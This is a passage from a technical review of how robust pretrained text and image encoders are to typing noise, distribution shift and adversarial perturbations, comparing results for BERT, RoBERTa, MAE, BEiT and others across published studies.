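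The test consisted of easy multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, and altered versions that native speakers had prepared in five languages. "Noise" here includes typing errors, spacing mistakes, look-alike characters and scanning errors. These are the relative accuracy losses for five of the tokenizers and the average of all 14:

| Tokenizer | English spelling and grammar | English noise | Noise in other languages | All kinds of alteration |
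|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 4% | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| Comma | 5% | 11% | 20% | 22% |
| Multilingual BERT | 11% | 18% | 22% | 24% |
| Tekken | 18% | 14% | 21% | 27% |
| Average of 14 | 11% | 15% | 21% | 24% |

Byte-level tokenization gave the smallest loss for English spelling and grammar and tied for the smallest under noise in other languages, but it was only slightly better than average under English noise. Altıntaş and colleagues describe ByT5's tokenizer as substantially more robust than standard subword methods, but it tied with three subword tokenizers across all kinds of alteration.

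TokenMonster, which has a vocabulary of just 32,000 entries built from English text, had the best overall result. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it did well because it is consistent. Many tokenizers have separate entries for "hello" with and without a space in front, while TokenMonster uses one entry for both, so a small change in the text is less likely to change the token sequence. However, the model that used TokenMonster was less accurate on the unaltered questions.

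Altıntaş and colleagues trained each model on the same number of tokens, so the byte model learned from about 100 gigabytes of text and the model with Gemma-2's tokenizer from 471. They retrained four models on equal amounts of text and concluded that the amount of text did not explain the differences in robustness. They also trained models of three sizes with one tokenizer. The average loss was 26% with 300 million and with 1 billion parameters, and 22% with 7 billion. They conclude that the tokenizer matters more than size, except for noise, which the larger models handled better.

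Replacing multilingual BERT's tokenizer with bytes reduced the performance loss caused by English noise from 18% to 14%. Switching from BERT to PIXEL reduced the loss caused by noise on SST-2 from 20.4% to 3.5%. The tasks and the noise differ too much for a direct comparison, but the much smaller effect in the controlled byte experiment is a reason to doubt that removing the subword vocabulary explains all of PIXEL's robustness.

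## Images with hidden or altered patches

Differences between tokenizers complicate most comparisons of text encoders, but image encoders mostly avoid this problem. The usual design, the vision transformer, cuts a picture into square patches on a fixed grid and treats each patch as a token. A small change to the picture alters what some patches contain but not how many there are or where they lie. Researchers can therefore vary what the encoder predicts in pretraining while keeping the input units the same.

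### Predicting pixels or codes

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the masked autoencoder (MAE), which PIXEL applies to rendered text. MAE splits an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and removes 147 of them (75%) at random. The encoder processes only the remaining 49, without mask tokens, and a small decoder predicts the missing pixels. During fine-tuning, the encoder processes complete images. MAE removes so many patches because neighbouring patches look alike, so the model could fill a few gaps just by extending lines and colours.

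Kaiming He and colleagues also tested putting mask symbols into the encoder's input, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With a frozen encoder and a simple classifier, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 59.6%. With full fine-tuning it fell only from 84.9% to 84.2%, so fine-tuning corrects most of the mismatch that mask symbols cause, at least on clean pictures.

*BEiT* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) stays closer to BERT. It replaces about 40% of the patches with mask symbols, in blocks of at least 16 patches. For each masked patch, the encoder predicts one of 8,192 codes, which come from a separate network trained to compress images into codes and reconstruct them. The loss is the same as BERT's, with codes in place of vocabulary entries.

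Bao and colleagues had the encoder predict codes rather than pixels because they expected pixel prediction to make it concentrate on fine detail and on relations between nearby patches. When they replaced the codes with pixels, ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.9% to 81.0%. An encoder that predicted the codes of all patches reached 82.6% with masking and 81.7% without it. The choice of target therefore affected BEiT's clean accuracy more than masking did.

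On clean pictures, MAE seems to do as well predicting pixels as predicting BEiT's codes. He and colleagues trained a base-sized model on each target, and both scored 83.6%, provided that the pixels in each patch were rescaled to a common mean and spread.

### Accuracy under attack

An adversarial perturbation of a picture usually changes all of its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), assumes that the attacker has the classifier's parameters. It repeats the step

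$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \mu\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big),$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss, $y$ the correct label and $\mu$ the step size. Each step moves every colour value in the direction that increases the loss. The operation $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ then pulls back any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original. A limit of $\epsilon = 1/255$ allows a change of one level on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

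Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, attacked five ImageNet classifiers that share one architecture, the base-sized vision transformer. Besides MAE and BEiT, they tested PeCo, a relative of BEiT whose codes are meant to capture more of a picture's meaning. MoCo v3 represents contrastive training, with two altered views of one picture as the matching inputs. The fifth model learned from labels alone. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained encoders for 100 passes over the labelled pictures, without any adversarial examples. These are the accuracies in per cent:

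| Pretraining | Clean | PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8 | 26.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 18.6 |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1 | 32.1 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 25.2 |
| BEiT | 83.2 | 25.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 21.6 |
| PeCo | 84.5 | 31.2 | 3.9 | 13.1 | 24.0 |
| MAE | 83.6 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

(AutoAttack combines several attacks, and C&W is another attack that uses the classifier's gradients.)

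MAE has the second-best clean accuracy and by far the worst accuracy under attack. Under PGD at the lower limit, it loses 83% of its clean accuracy, compared with 70% for BEiT and 68% for the supervised model. BEiT and PeCo come close to the supervised model or beat it, depending on the attack. MoCo v3 is slightly ahead of the masked encoders in most columns, although its clean accuracy is a little lower than theirs and PeCo beats it under PGD at 1/255.

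None of the five models is robust in any useful sense. At 1/255, AutoAttack reduced every model's accuracy to 0.4% or less. The comparison is only among fragile models, and it is no evidence that masking protects a classifier against this kind of attack.

*AEMIM* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also found a low score for MAE, measuring 11.9% on 5,000 ImageNet pictures under PGD with a nearly identical limit. Huang and colleagues also ran attacks that limit the overall size of the change instead of the change to each value. MAE came last in all eight of those tests, though in one it was only 0.3 points behind the supervised model.

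Pretraining may not explain the whole gap. Huang and colleagues describe a shared recipe of 800 passes for the masked encoders, but their clean accuracy for MAE, 83.6%, is the figure that He and colleagues published for 1,600 passes. Xiang and colleagues got 83.3% with 800. Fine-tuning may also account for some of MAE's weakness. Huang and colleagues note that MAE's pretrained layers often receive larger learning rates in fine-tuning than those of BEiT and PeCo. The attack disturbed MAE's vectors more than those of the other masked encoders only in the last three layers, which Huang and colleagues suspect fine-tuning had changed the most.

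### Reliance on fine detail

Huang and colleagues attribute MAE's weakness to the frequencies it relies on. Low frequencies carry a picture's broad shapes and areas of colour, while medium and high frequencies carry edges, textures and noise. An encoder that must predict exact pixels has to use some of its capacity for textures and noise, much of which a code can leave out. Adversarial perturbations of photographs consist mostly of medium and high frequencies, so they would do the most harm to an encoder that depends on those frequencies.

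To test this, they removed the medium and high frequencies from clean pictures with filters of several sizes. MAE was less accurate on the filtered pictures than the other masked encoders and the supervised model. They also computed how strongly each frequency affected the classifiers' loss, and again MAE depended more on medium and high frequencies.

These tests show that MAE needs fine detail, but not that this need makes it easy to attack. A change to MAE's pretraining gives better evidence of that link. Huang and colleagues kept the pixel target and added a second one, using a small pretrained network to compare the reconstruction with the original picture. This rewards the reconstruction for matching the picture's content as well as its pixels. Accuracy under PGD at 1/255 rose from 1.9% to 9.3%, slightly above the supervised model's, and clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 83.9%.

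This is the strongest evidence that the prediction target matters, because the model still learned by filling masked gaps. The comparison of MAE with BEiT is weaker evidence because BEiT also hides fewer patches, hides them in blocks, gives its encoder mask symbols, and uses codes from a network trained on 250 million additional pictures. But the small network in the modified MAE was also pretrained, so outside knowledge may account for part of the modified MAE's gain. It would be useful to attack the version of MAE that predicts codes, which Huang and colleagues did not do.

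Their proposed defence, which adds a learned pattern to each picture before classification, offers some support for the frequency explanation. Under PGD at 1/255, MAE kept 69.3% accuracy when the pattern was in the medium and high frequencies, but only 2.6% when it was in the low and medium frequencies. The defence is probably weaker than the 69.3% suggests, since AutoAttack still cut accuracy to 15.9%.

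### The robustness of contrastive training

Huang and colleagues suggest that MoCo v3's lead comes from strong augmentation, meaning the cropping, recolouring and other changes used to make two views of each picture. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, give more credit to the design of the method. They compared seven encoders trained without labels or image reconstruction, mostly using ResNet-50, an older type of network. With the encoders frozen, MoCo v3 was the most robust on ImageNet. On average, the attacks reduced its accuracy from 74.6% to 40.5%, and a supervised model's from 76.1% to 34.5%.

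Across three generations of MoCo, the relative drop in accuracy shrank from 71% to 52% to 46%. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to extra layers between the encoder and the loss function in the later versions. They concede that they couldn't fully control for augmentation because the developers had not released the models needed to do so.

MoCo v3 was less robust with a vision transformer than with ResNet-50. The lead of label-free pretraining over supervised pretraining narrowed considerably after fine-tuning, so it is risky to attribute a fine-tuned classifier's robustness to its pretraining. The study included no masked encoder, so it does not test the 2023 finding about MAE.

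### Shifted versions of ImageNet

MAE looks much better when it is not under attack. In *SupMAE*, Liang, Li and Marculescu (2022) compared it with DeiT, a supervised vision transformer of the same size, on four altered versions of ImageNet: images with corruptions such as blur and noise, natural photographs that are hard to classify, renditions such as paintings and cartoons, and sketches. They also tested their own model, SupMAE, which is additionally pretrained to predict an image's category from the visible quarter of its patches.

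Kaiming He and colleagues had already tested MAE on the same four sets, against supervised models they trained themselves. The table combines results from the two studies. The first row is an error score, so lower is better. The average uses 100 minus that score.

| Test set | MAE, base | DeiT, base | Supervised (He), base | SupMAE, base | MAE, huge | Supervised (He), huge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
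| Corruptions (error) | 51.7 | 47.4 | 45.8 | 48.1 | 33.8 | 41.3 |
| Hard photographs | 35.9 | 27.9 | 27.2 | 35.5 | 68.2 | 33.1 |
| Renditions | 48.3 | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.0 | 64.4 | 50.3 |
| Sketches | 34.5 | 32.0 | 35.6 | 36.0 | 49.6 | 38.0 |
| Average | 41.8 | 39.5 | 41.6 | 43.6 | 62.1 | 45.0 |

MAE's average is 2.3 points above DeiT's, mainly because it does better on the hard photographs. It does worse than DeiT on corrupted pictures, where the damage is most like typing errors. MAE's average is only slightly above that of the stronger supervised model from He and colleagues, which does better than MAE on three of the four sets.

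The results are very different for larger models. The huge MAE, with 632 million parameters instead of 86 million, beats its supervised counterpart on all four sets, by 17 points on average. The supervised models hardly improved with size, and He and colleagues report that the larger ones tended to overfit. Masked pretraining may therefore help because it lets a large network learn from 1.3 million images without memorising them, rather than because it teaches the network to cope with damaged images.

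A model can handle these shifts better than another and still be more vulnerable to attack. The base-sized MAE does better than DeiT on three of the four sets, but under PGD it keeps about half as much accuracy as a supervised model with the same architecture and clean score as DeiT. Its poor result on corruptions fits the frequency explanation, since blur removes fine detail and noise hides it. A breakdown by type of corruption would help check this. Huang and colleagues attacked only base-sized models, so the huge MAE may or may not share the weakness.

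SupMAE is further evidence that the target matters. It hides as many patches as MAE, but its added task raises the average by 1.8 points and lowers the corruption error by 3.6.

Xiang and colleagues changed MAE's input instead. Their method, AEMIM, also trains the model to reconstruct images from masked adversarial versions, a form of noise augmentation in pretraining. The average on the four natural-shift sets rose from 41.8 to 44.0, a larger gain than under most attacks. Under PGD with a limit of about 0.5/255, accuracy rose from 11.9% to 16.0%, still well below the 26.2% that Huang and colleagues measured for the supervised model. Under a weaker, single-step attack, AEMIM beat MAE by 1.5 points at a limit of 1/255 but did slightly worse than MAE at 8/255.

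### Missing patches

Pictures with missing patches are the inputs most like those MAE sees in pretraining, so masking is most likely to help here. He et al. pretrained a model with 75% of patches hidden, then tested it on pictures with even more hidden. Its reconstructions differed from the originals but remained plausible. That is a good sign for the pretrained encoder's robustness, but they did not measure how accurately a fine-tuned classifier labels pictures with missing patches.

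Fine-tuning on complete pictures may weaken or remove an encoder's ability to handle missing patches. RoBERTa no longer handled mask symbols reliably after fine-tuning on complete text. SupMAE might do better because it learns to classify from a quarter of the patches, but its fine-tuning also uses complete pictures. A direct test would be easy, since it needs only the existing classifiers and a program that removes patches from the test pictures.

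MAE's robustness probably depends on whether patches are omitted or altered. Its encoder is pretrained on images with patches omitted, whereas dirt on a lens or a black bar across a photograph fills patches with false content. Software that can detect the damaged patches could omit them from the input, leaving the kind of gap the encoder was trained on. Otherwise, the encoder itself has to distinguish false content from real, which MAE's pretraining does not train it to do.

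## Text from a different source than the training data

The best-known evidence that pretrained encoders are robust concerns distribution shift, where the words are intact and the encoder has no gaps to fill. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared BERT and related models with older language models on seven datasets in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They concluded that the pretrained encoders lose much less performance when the source of the text changes.

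### Seven datasets and thirteen models

To create a shift, Hendrycks and colleagues needed texts that share a task and a set of labels but come from different sources. They paired two datasets and split the other five:

- SST-2 has short extracts from professional film reviews, and IMDb has full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. A model trains on one and is tested on the other.
- Yelp restaurant reviews divide into American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese food.
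- Amazon reviews divide into five categories of clothing, plus music and films. The model predicts the number of stars.
- STS-B, the collection of sentence pairs with similarity ratings, divides into two sources of news sentences (Headlines and MSRpar) and two of captions (for images and for videos).
- ReCoRD, a reading comprehension dataset, divides into articles from CNN and from the Daily Mail.
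- MNLI divides by genre. The models trained on telephone conversations, and the tests added letters and face-to-face conversations.

The thirteen models fall into three groups. The simplest is a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. The second group starts from word2vec or GloVe, two published sets of fixed word vectors, and combines the vectors by averaging them or by using an LSTM or a ConvNet (a network that slides filters along the sentence). The third group is BERT in two sizes, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT. The second group is also partly pretrained, because word2vec and GloVe vectors come from large amounts of unlabelled text, but the network that combines them learns only from labelled examples.

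### How much accuracy the models lost

The paper's most striking result is that an LSTM's performance on sentence similarity fell by "over 35%" while RoBERTa's improved slightly. This matches the test in which models trained on image captions and then rated video captions. The LSTM's correlation with human ratings fell from 75.7 to 38.3 (on a scale where 100 is perfect), while RoBERTa's rose from 94.2 to 94.3. The 35% is therefore a drop in points, and the relative loss is 49%. RoBERTa's score fell in the other three similarity tests, including a drop of 15.8 points when it trained on headlines and rated MSRpar sentences.

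On MNLI, BERT scored 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. These scores differ by at most 1.5 points, but they don't establish that pretraining is the reason, because Hendrycks and colleagues report no scores for the older models on this task. The three genres may also be similar for this task.

A drop in score between two test sets can also reflect a difference in their difficulty. On ReCoRD, BERT lost 6.6 points when trained on CNN and tested on the Daily Mail, but gained 3.6 points in the opposite direction, presumably because the CNN questions are easier. Averaging the two directions cancels this effect. The table gives these averages for the datasets with full results for the older models, calculated from the scores in Hendrycks et al. For Yelp, it averages all twelve combinations of cuisines.

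| Average drop in points | LSTM, word2vec | ConvNet, word2vec | BERT, smaller | BERT, larger | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, captions | 38.9 | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Similarity, news | 52.3 | 41.9 | 11.5 | 17.3 | 9.4 |
| Film reviews | 17.9 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The pretrained encoders have a very large advantage on sentence similarity, a moderate one on film reviews and none on restaurant reviews. Their advantage on reading comprehension is also small. By the same calculation, the older model for ReCoRD lost 1.6 points and the smaller BERT lost 1.5, while RoBERTa gained 0.4.

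Part of BERT's advantage on similarity may come from reading both sentences together. In standard fine-tuning, its encoder can compare them word by word, which seems likely to carry over better to a new source than comparing two separate sentence vectors, as the LSTM and the ConvNet do. The older models were also weak even without a change of source. When trained and tested on MSRpar, the LSTM scored 46.7, compared with 78.8 for BERT.

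On Amazon reviews, BERT performed well when the product category changed from men's to women's clothing but poorly when it changed from baby clothing to music. Hendrycks and colleagues describe pretrained encoders as "moderately robust", which seems fair.

### Size, distillation and pretraining data

Hendrycks and colleagues found that the performance gap between familiar and new sources was no smaller for larger versions of BERT and ALBERT. The BERT results in the table are consistent with this, as the larger version's performance dropped more than the smaller one's on news sentences.

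They also report that distillation, the training of a small model to imitate a large one, can reduce robustness, but their evidence is mixed. DistilBERT lost 10.2 points from CNN to the Daily Mail, against 6.6 for BERT. In the opposite direction it gained 7.2 points, so its average loss of 1.5 points is the same as BERT's. On restaurant reviews, DistilBERT's accuracy rose slightly on average when the cuisine changed.

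RoBERTa was usually the most robust model, and Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to its larger and more diverse pretraining data. This explanation is plausible and fits RoBERTa's results on rare words and typing errors. But RoBERTa also differs from BERT in the length and details of its training, and no experiment in the study varies the data alone.

### Confidence on foreign text

A classifier for film reviews has no right answer for a post about motorcycles. Ideally it would be unsure, so that a program could set the post aside. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on SST-2 and giving them text from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts, news sentences and image captions. They gave each text $x$ the anomaly score

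$$s(x) = -\max_y\, p(y \mid x),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to label $y$. With two labels, the score runs from −1 (certain) to −0.5 (undecided).

The measure is the false alarm rate at 95% recall. Suppose an engineer sets a threshold on the score that catches 95% of the foreign texts. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine film reviews that the same threshold flags. Perfect separation gives 0%, and random scores give 95%. These are the averages over the five datasets:

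| Classifier | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| LSTM, word2vec | 92.2% |
| Bag of words | 88.4% |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 63.1% |
| RoBERTa | 43.0% |
| DistilBERT | 42.5% |
| BERT, smaller | 33.0% |
| BERT, larger | 30.5% |

On newsgroup posts, the bag-of-words model had a false alarm rate of 100%, which is worse than chance. The pretrained encoders did much better, but they would still discard a third of the genuine reviews, so they are of little practical use as filters.

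RoBERTa was better than BERT at classifying text from a new source, but its false alarm rate on news sentences was higher, at 65% against 48% for the smaller BERT. On a measure that averages over all thresholds, RoBERTa was marginally ahead (88.7 against 88.1), so its higher false alarm rate seems to come from a minority of texts from other sources that it classifies with great confidence. Some of that confidence may be reasonable, since a news sentence can also express approval or disapproval. RoBERTa's more diverse pretraining data did not reliably make it less confident on such texts.

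Later work gives less reason to rely on a model's confidence as a warning of errors. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested a detector of machine-written text on ten domains, each left out of training in turn. The detector performed much worse on these domains than on familiar ones, yet for 99.4% of 10,000 texts it gave a probability of at most 5% or at least 95% that the text was machine-written. High confidence was not wrong in itself, because each text had a right answer, but confidence that hardly varies doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

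Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and two related models to classify posts as normal, depression, anxiety or stress. The average gap between BERT's confidence and its accuracy was 0.06 on posts from the same source as the training data, 0.23 on Reddit comments and 0.51 on tweets. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of a category above a random non-member, fell from 0.98 to 0.65 on Reddit and 0.60 on Twitter. RoBERTa's results were almost the same.

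The labels account for some of this failure. The Reddit and Twitter datasets are labelled with emotions, which Pall and Yadav converted into the four categories. They counted anger as stress, for example, so a model could interpret an angry comment correctly and still get the category wrong. The training posts were also far longer than the test posts. Rescaling the models' confidence with a sample of labelled posts from the new platform removed 88% of the gap, but made the models no better at telling the categories apart. Further fine-tuning on the same sample (625 Reddit comments or 286 tweets) raised the AUC by 0.22 on average.

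### What the 2020 study can say about masking

Every pretrained encoder that Hendrycks and colleagues tested was trained on masked text or, in DistilBERT's case, learned from a model that was. The older models differ from these encoders in architecture, in what their pretraining covered and in how they process a pair of sentences. No comparison changes only the training objective, so the study is good evidence that pretrained Transformers are more robust than the older models, but almost no evidence that masking in particular contributes to this.

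Hendrycks and colleagues list the quantity of pretraining data as one of several partial explanations for BERT's greater robustness. They also point out that models built on GloVe were less robust than BERT, even though GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. It may still matter a good deal, because GloVe stores what it learns in one fixed vector per word, whereas BERT's pretraining trains the entire network.

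Another of their partial explanations is self-supervised training, in which a model learns from unlabelled data by predicting something about it. Their evidence comes from earlier experiments with images. Even if that evidence carries over to text, it would not favour masking over causal pretraining or replaced-token detection, because those are self-supervised too.

They reject the explanation that pretrained models are simply more accurate, since higher accuracy on familiar text does not always shrink the gap between familiar and new text. Later benchmarks suggest that accuracy explains more than this implies. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found a roughly linear relation between accuracy on familiar and new sources for most tasks. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found the same for classifying sentiment and finding names.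 In its experiments, a point gained on the familiar source usually brought less than a point on the new one, so better models were more accurate on both but had larger gaps.

Models that are robust to text from a new source are also not necessarily robust to other problems with the data. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, trained similar models on film reviews after flipping some of the labels, which corrupts the training answers but not the text. They report that with 30% of labels flipped, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 80.4% for pretrained encoders and from 86.3% to 82.9% for LSTMs. The encoder comparison is misleading because 80.4% is the score of the smaller BERT alone. The average over their three encoders fell from 93.3% to 85.7%, which is still a larger drop than the LSTMs' but leaves the encoders more accurate.

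### Pretraining objectives compared on GLUE-X

*GLUE-X* comes closer to a test of masking because it includes models with other objectives. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 19 pretrained models on eight tasks from GLUE and tested them on 15 datasets from other sources. On average, the models lost 20% of their score. These are the relative losses for six families of models, with 109 to 139 million parameters in the smaller versions and 334 to 406 million in the larger ones:

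| Model | Pretraining | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Masking | 19.4% | 18.5% |
| BART | Denoising | 20.7% | 19.2% |
| ELECTRA | Replaced-token detection | 21.1% | 16.3% |
| XLNet | Permuted language modelling | 21.5% | 19.7% |
| BERT | Masking | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| GPT-2 | Causal | 22.9% | 20.5% |

RoBERTa is near the top and BERT near the bottom although both were pretrained with masking, which would be unexpected if masking were the main source of robustness. The smaller BERT lost a point less than the smaller GPT-2, and the larger BERT lost half a point more than its causal counterpart. Both differences are smaller than the gap between BERT and RoBERTa. The models also differ in their pretraining text, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it gives no evidence that masking has a special benefit.

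The larger ELECTRA did best, with a three-point lead over RoBERTa on the new sources, but this is weak evidence that replaced-token detection makes an encoder more robust. Half of the lead comes from a single task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Replaced-token detection is good practice for that task because it trains ELECTRA to find words that don't belong. ELECTRA's lead on the other seven tasks is small, and the smaller ELECTRA did worse than the smaller RoBERTa.

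*GLUE-X* also weakens the earlier finding about size, since the larger version lost less in all six model families. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) also reports that bigger embedding models did better on datasets they had not trained on. Distillation again looked slightly harmful, with DistilBERT losing 22.8%.

Yang and colleagues gave the same test to people, who saw instructions and a few examples from the familiar source and then labelled texts from other sources. Their scores fell by about 8%, so some of each model's loss probably comes from test sets that are harder or labelled by slightly different rules. But even the best model's score fell twice as much as people's scores did.

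A researcher could make a cleaner comparison by fine-tuning the matched masked and causal models of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues on one source and testing them on another. The medical encoders of Touchent and de la Clergerie can't replace that test, because they were already trained on medical text and so don't show how an encoder copes with a new source without first adapting to it.

### Harder shifts

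Yuan and colleagues argue that many earlier tests were too easy. They measured how similar datasets are by averaging the vectors of each dataset's texts and comparing the averages. SST and IMDb, the two film-review datasets in the 2020 study, had a similarity of 85 out of 100, among the highest of all pairs of sentiment datasets. A T5 model trained on Amazon reviews scored 90.9% on Amazon and 92.7% on IMDb, so switching to IMDb did not lower its score.

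They therefore built a benchmark, BOSS, from datasets that differ more from the training data and cause larger drops in performance. The first three rows below are for T5, which was pretrained to fill in hidden spans of text, and the last is for the encoder DeBERTa.

| Task and training data | Familiar source | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Amazon reviews | 90.9 | 75.2 (film reviews), 49.9 (tweets), 47.4 (DynaSent) |
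| Inference, MNLI | 89.4 | 63.3 (WANLI), 37.1 (contracts), 36.2 (ANLI) |
| Questions, SQuAD | 93.1 | 63.8 (CNN news), 51.2 (AdversarialQA), 37.5 (SearchQA) |
| Names, Wikipedia | 79.9 | 69.1 (Reuters news), 48.0 (legal text), 45.5 (social media) |

Two of the inference scores are barely above the 33% expected from guessing, whereas BERT scored 81% to 82% across MNLI's genres. However, Yuan and colleagues selected datasets partly because a model did badly on them. DynaSent, ANLI and AdversarialQA also contain examples that people wrote to defeat a model, so their scores reflect more than a change of source. An ordinary change of source probably lowers scores less than this table suggests, but more than the 2020 study suggested.

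Five standard methods for improving robustness brought little benefit. One was EDA, a form of noise augmentation that randomly swaps, deletes, inserts or replaces words. On the three new sentiment sources, it changed accuracy by −1.0, −1.9 and +0.7 points. Noise augmentation helps against typing errors because the errors it adds resemble those in the test data, but shuffling the words of an Amazon review does not make it more like a tweet.

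Without any examples of the task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.5% on DynaSent and 68.3% on tweets, far above the fine-tuned T5, but it scored below T5 on Amazon reviews, with 85.6%. Its accuracy may have dropped less across sources because it never specialised in one. It is also much larger than T5, and Yuan and colleagues warn that its pretraining data may have included the test sets.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

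Newer masked encoders still lose accuracy when the source changes. In one comparison in *xList-Hate* (2026), ModernBERT, an updated version of BERT, was trained on a single hate-speech dataset. Its AUC was 0.86 on that dataset and averaged 0.68 on four others, which may define hate speech differently. *ToxSyn-PT* (2025) describes Portuguese classifiers trained on general social media as "nearly blind" to toxicity in datasets about minorities.

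A newer design does not always improve on BERT. *ModernBERT is More Efficient than Conventional BERT for Chest CT Findings Classification* (2025) compares ModernBERT with BERT on Japanese radiology reports, using about 18,000 for training. According to a summary in *TabiBERT* (2025), ModernBERT was as accurate as BERT on familiar reports and faster, but generalised less well to reports from outside the dataset.

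*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) found that a pretrained encoder lost more performance than a model that only counts words when both were tested on text from a different source, the reverse of the pattern in 2020. The study used a popular dataset for detecting fake news, in which all the genuine articles come from the news agency Reuters and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier can therefore do very well by recognising Reuters's style, without assessing whether anything is true.

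Verma removed the agency's name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles, then trained on some topics and tested on others. DistilBERT's F1 had been 0.999 on familiar topics. On new topics, its average precision, which measures how well a model ranks fake articles above genuine ones, fell by 12.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the word-count model. With the proportion of fake articles held constant, DistilBERT's F1 was 0.69 and the word-count model's was 0.94.

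Verma attributes this to more capable models exploiting misleading patterns more thoroughly. Fine-tuning reinforces any feature that separates the labels, and pretraining gives the encoder more ways to find such features. The result does not overturn the earlier comparisons, because it comes from one dataset with an unusually strong shortcut, and DistilBERT is one of the weaker pretrained encoders. On LIAR, a separate collection of political claims, every model Verma tested, including the simpler one, did only slightly better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57 compared with 0.50 for guessing.

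## Word substitutions chosen to fool a classifier

Unlike typing errors and changes of source, an attack can be tailored to a particular classifier. The attacker can try many versions of a message and keep one that the classifier gets wrong. The best-known test of BERT under these conditions is in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). It used a program called TextFooler, which replaces words with correctly spelled words of similar meaning, so a spelling checker would find no errors.

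### BERT under TextFooler

TextFooler uses only a classifier's predictions and confidence scores. It estimates which words matter most to the prediction and replaces them one by one with near-synonyms until the predicted label changes. An automatic check rejects replacements that seem to change the meaning too much.

Jin and colleagues used 1,000 test texts from each dataset. Each cell gives the accuracy on the original texts, followed by the share of texts that the classifier labelled correctly both before and after TextFooler's attack.

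| Dataset | ConvNet | LSTM | BERT | Words changed against BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 78.0 / 2.8 | 80.7 / 3.1 | 86.0 / 11.5 | 16.7% |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 89.2 / 0.0 | 89.8 / 0.3 | 90.9 / 13.6 | 6.1% |
| Yelp | 93.8 / 1.1 | 96.0 / 2.1 | 97.0 / 6.6 | 13.9% |
| AG's News | 91.5 / 1.5 | 91.3 / 3.8 | 94.2 / 12.5 | 22.0% |
| Fake news | 96.7 / 15.9 | 94.0 / 16.4 | 97.8 / 19.3 | 11.7% |

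Under TextFooler's attack, BERT lost 86% of its accuracy on average, the LSTM 94% and the ConvNet 95%. On all five datasets, TextFooler also had to change more words to fool BERT than to fool the other two. BERT was therefore somewhat more robust than the older models, but none of the three was reliable under attack.

BERT's advantage disappeared on SNLI, where a classifier judges whether one short sentence follows from another. BERT fell from 89.4% to 4.0% accuracy, and ESIM, an older model built for this task, fell from 86.5% to 5.1%.

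This comparison can't show an effect of masking because the models differ in too many other ways, as they did in the comparison with older models by Hendrycks and colleagues. Jin and colleagues also observe that models with higher accuracy on unaltered text were generally harder to attack.

To test how much of the accuracy loss depends on which words are replaced, a control experiment had TextFooler change the same share of words but pick them at random. BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on MR, 80.8% on AG's News and 59.2% on SNLI. This control is still harsher than fully random substitution, because TextFooler searched for the most damaging replacement for each word.

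### Judging whether the meaning survives

A wrong prediction is a failure only if the original label is still right for the changed text. Jin and colleagues had people check 100 attacked texts from MR and 100 from SNLI. The annotators' labels for the original and changed texts agreed in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. They rated the similarity of the changed texts to the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.91 for MR and 0.86 for SNLI.

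Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached a very different conclusion in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They examined the attack programs TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE on AG's News and short Yelp reviews. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, while BERT-Attack and BAE take theirs from BERT's predictions for a masked word.

Paid workers judged single substitutions rather than whole texts. For each program, they rated 100 pairs of words without context and another 100 within a fragment of about eleven words. They scored how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 5 meaning "somewhat agree".

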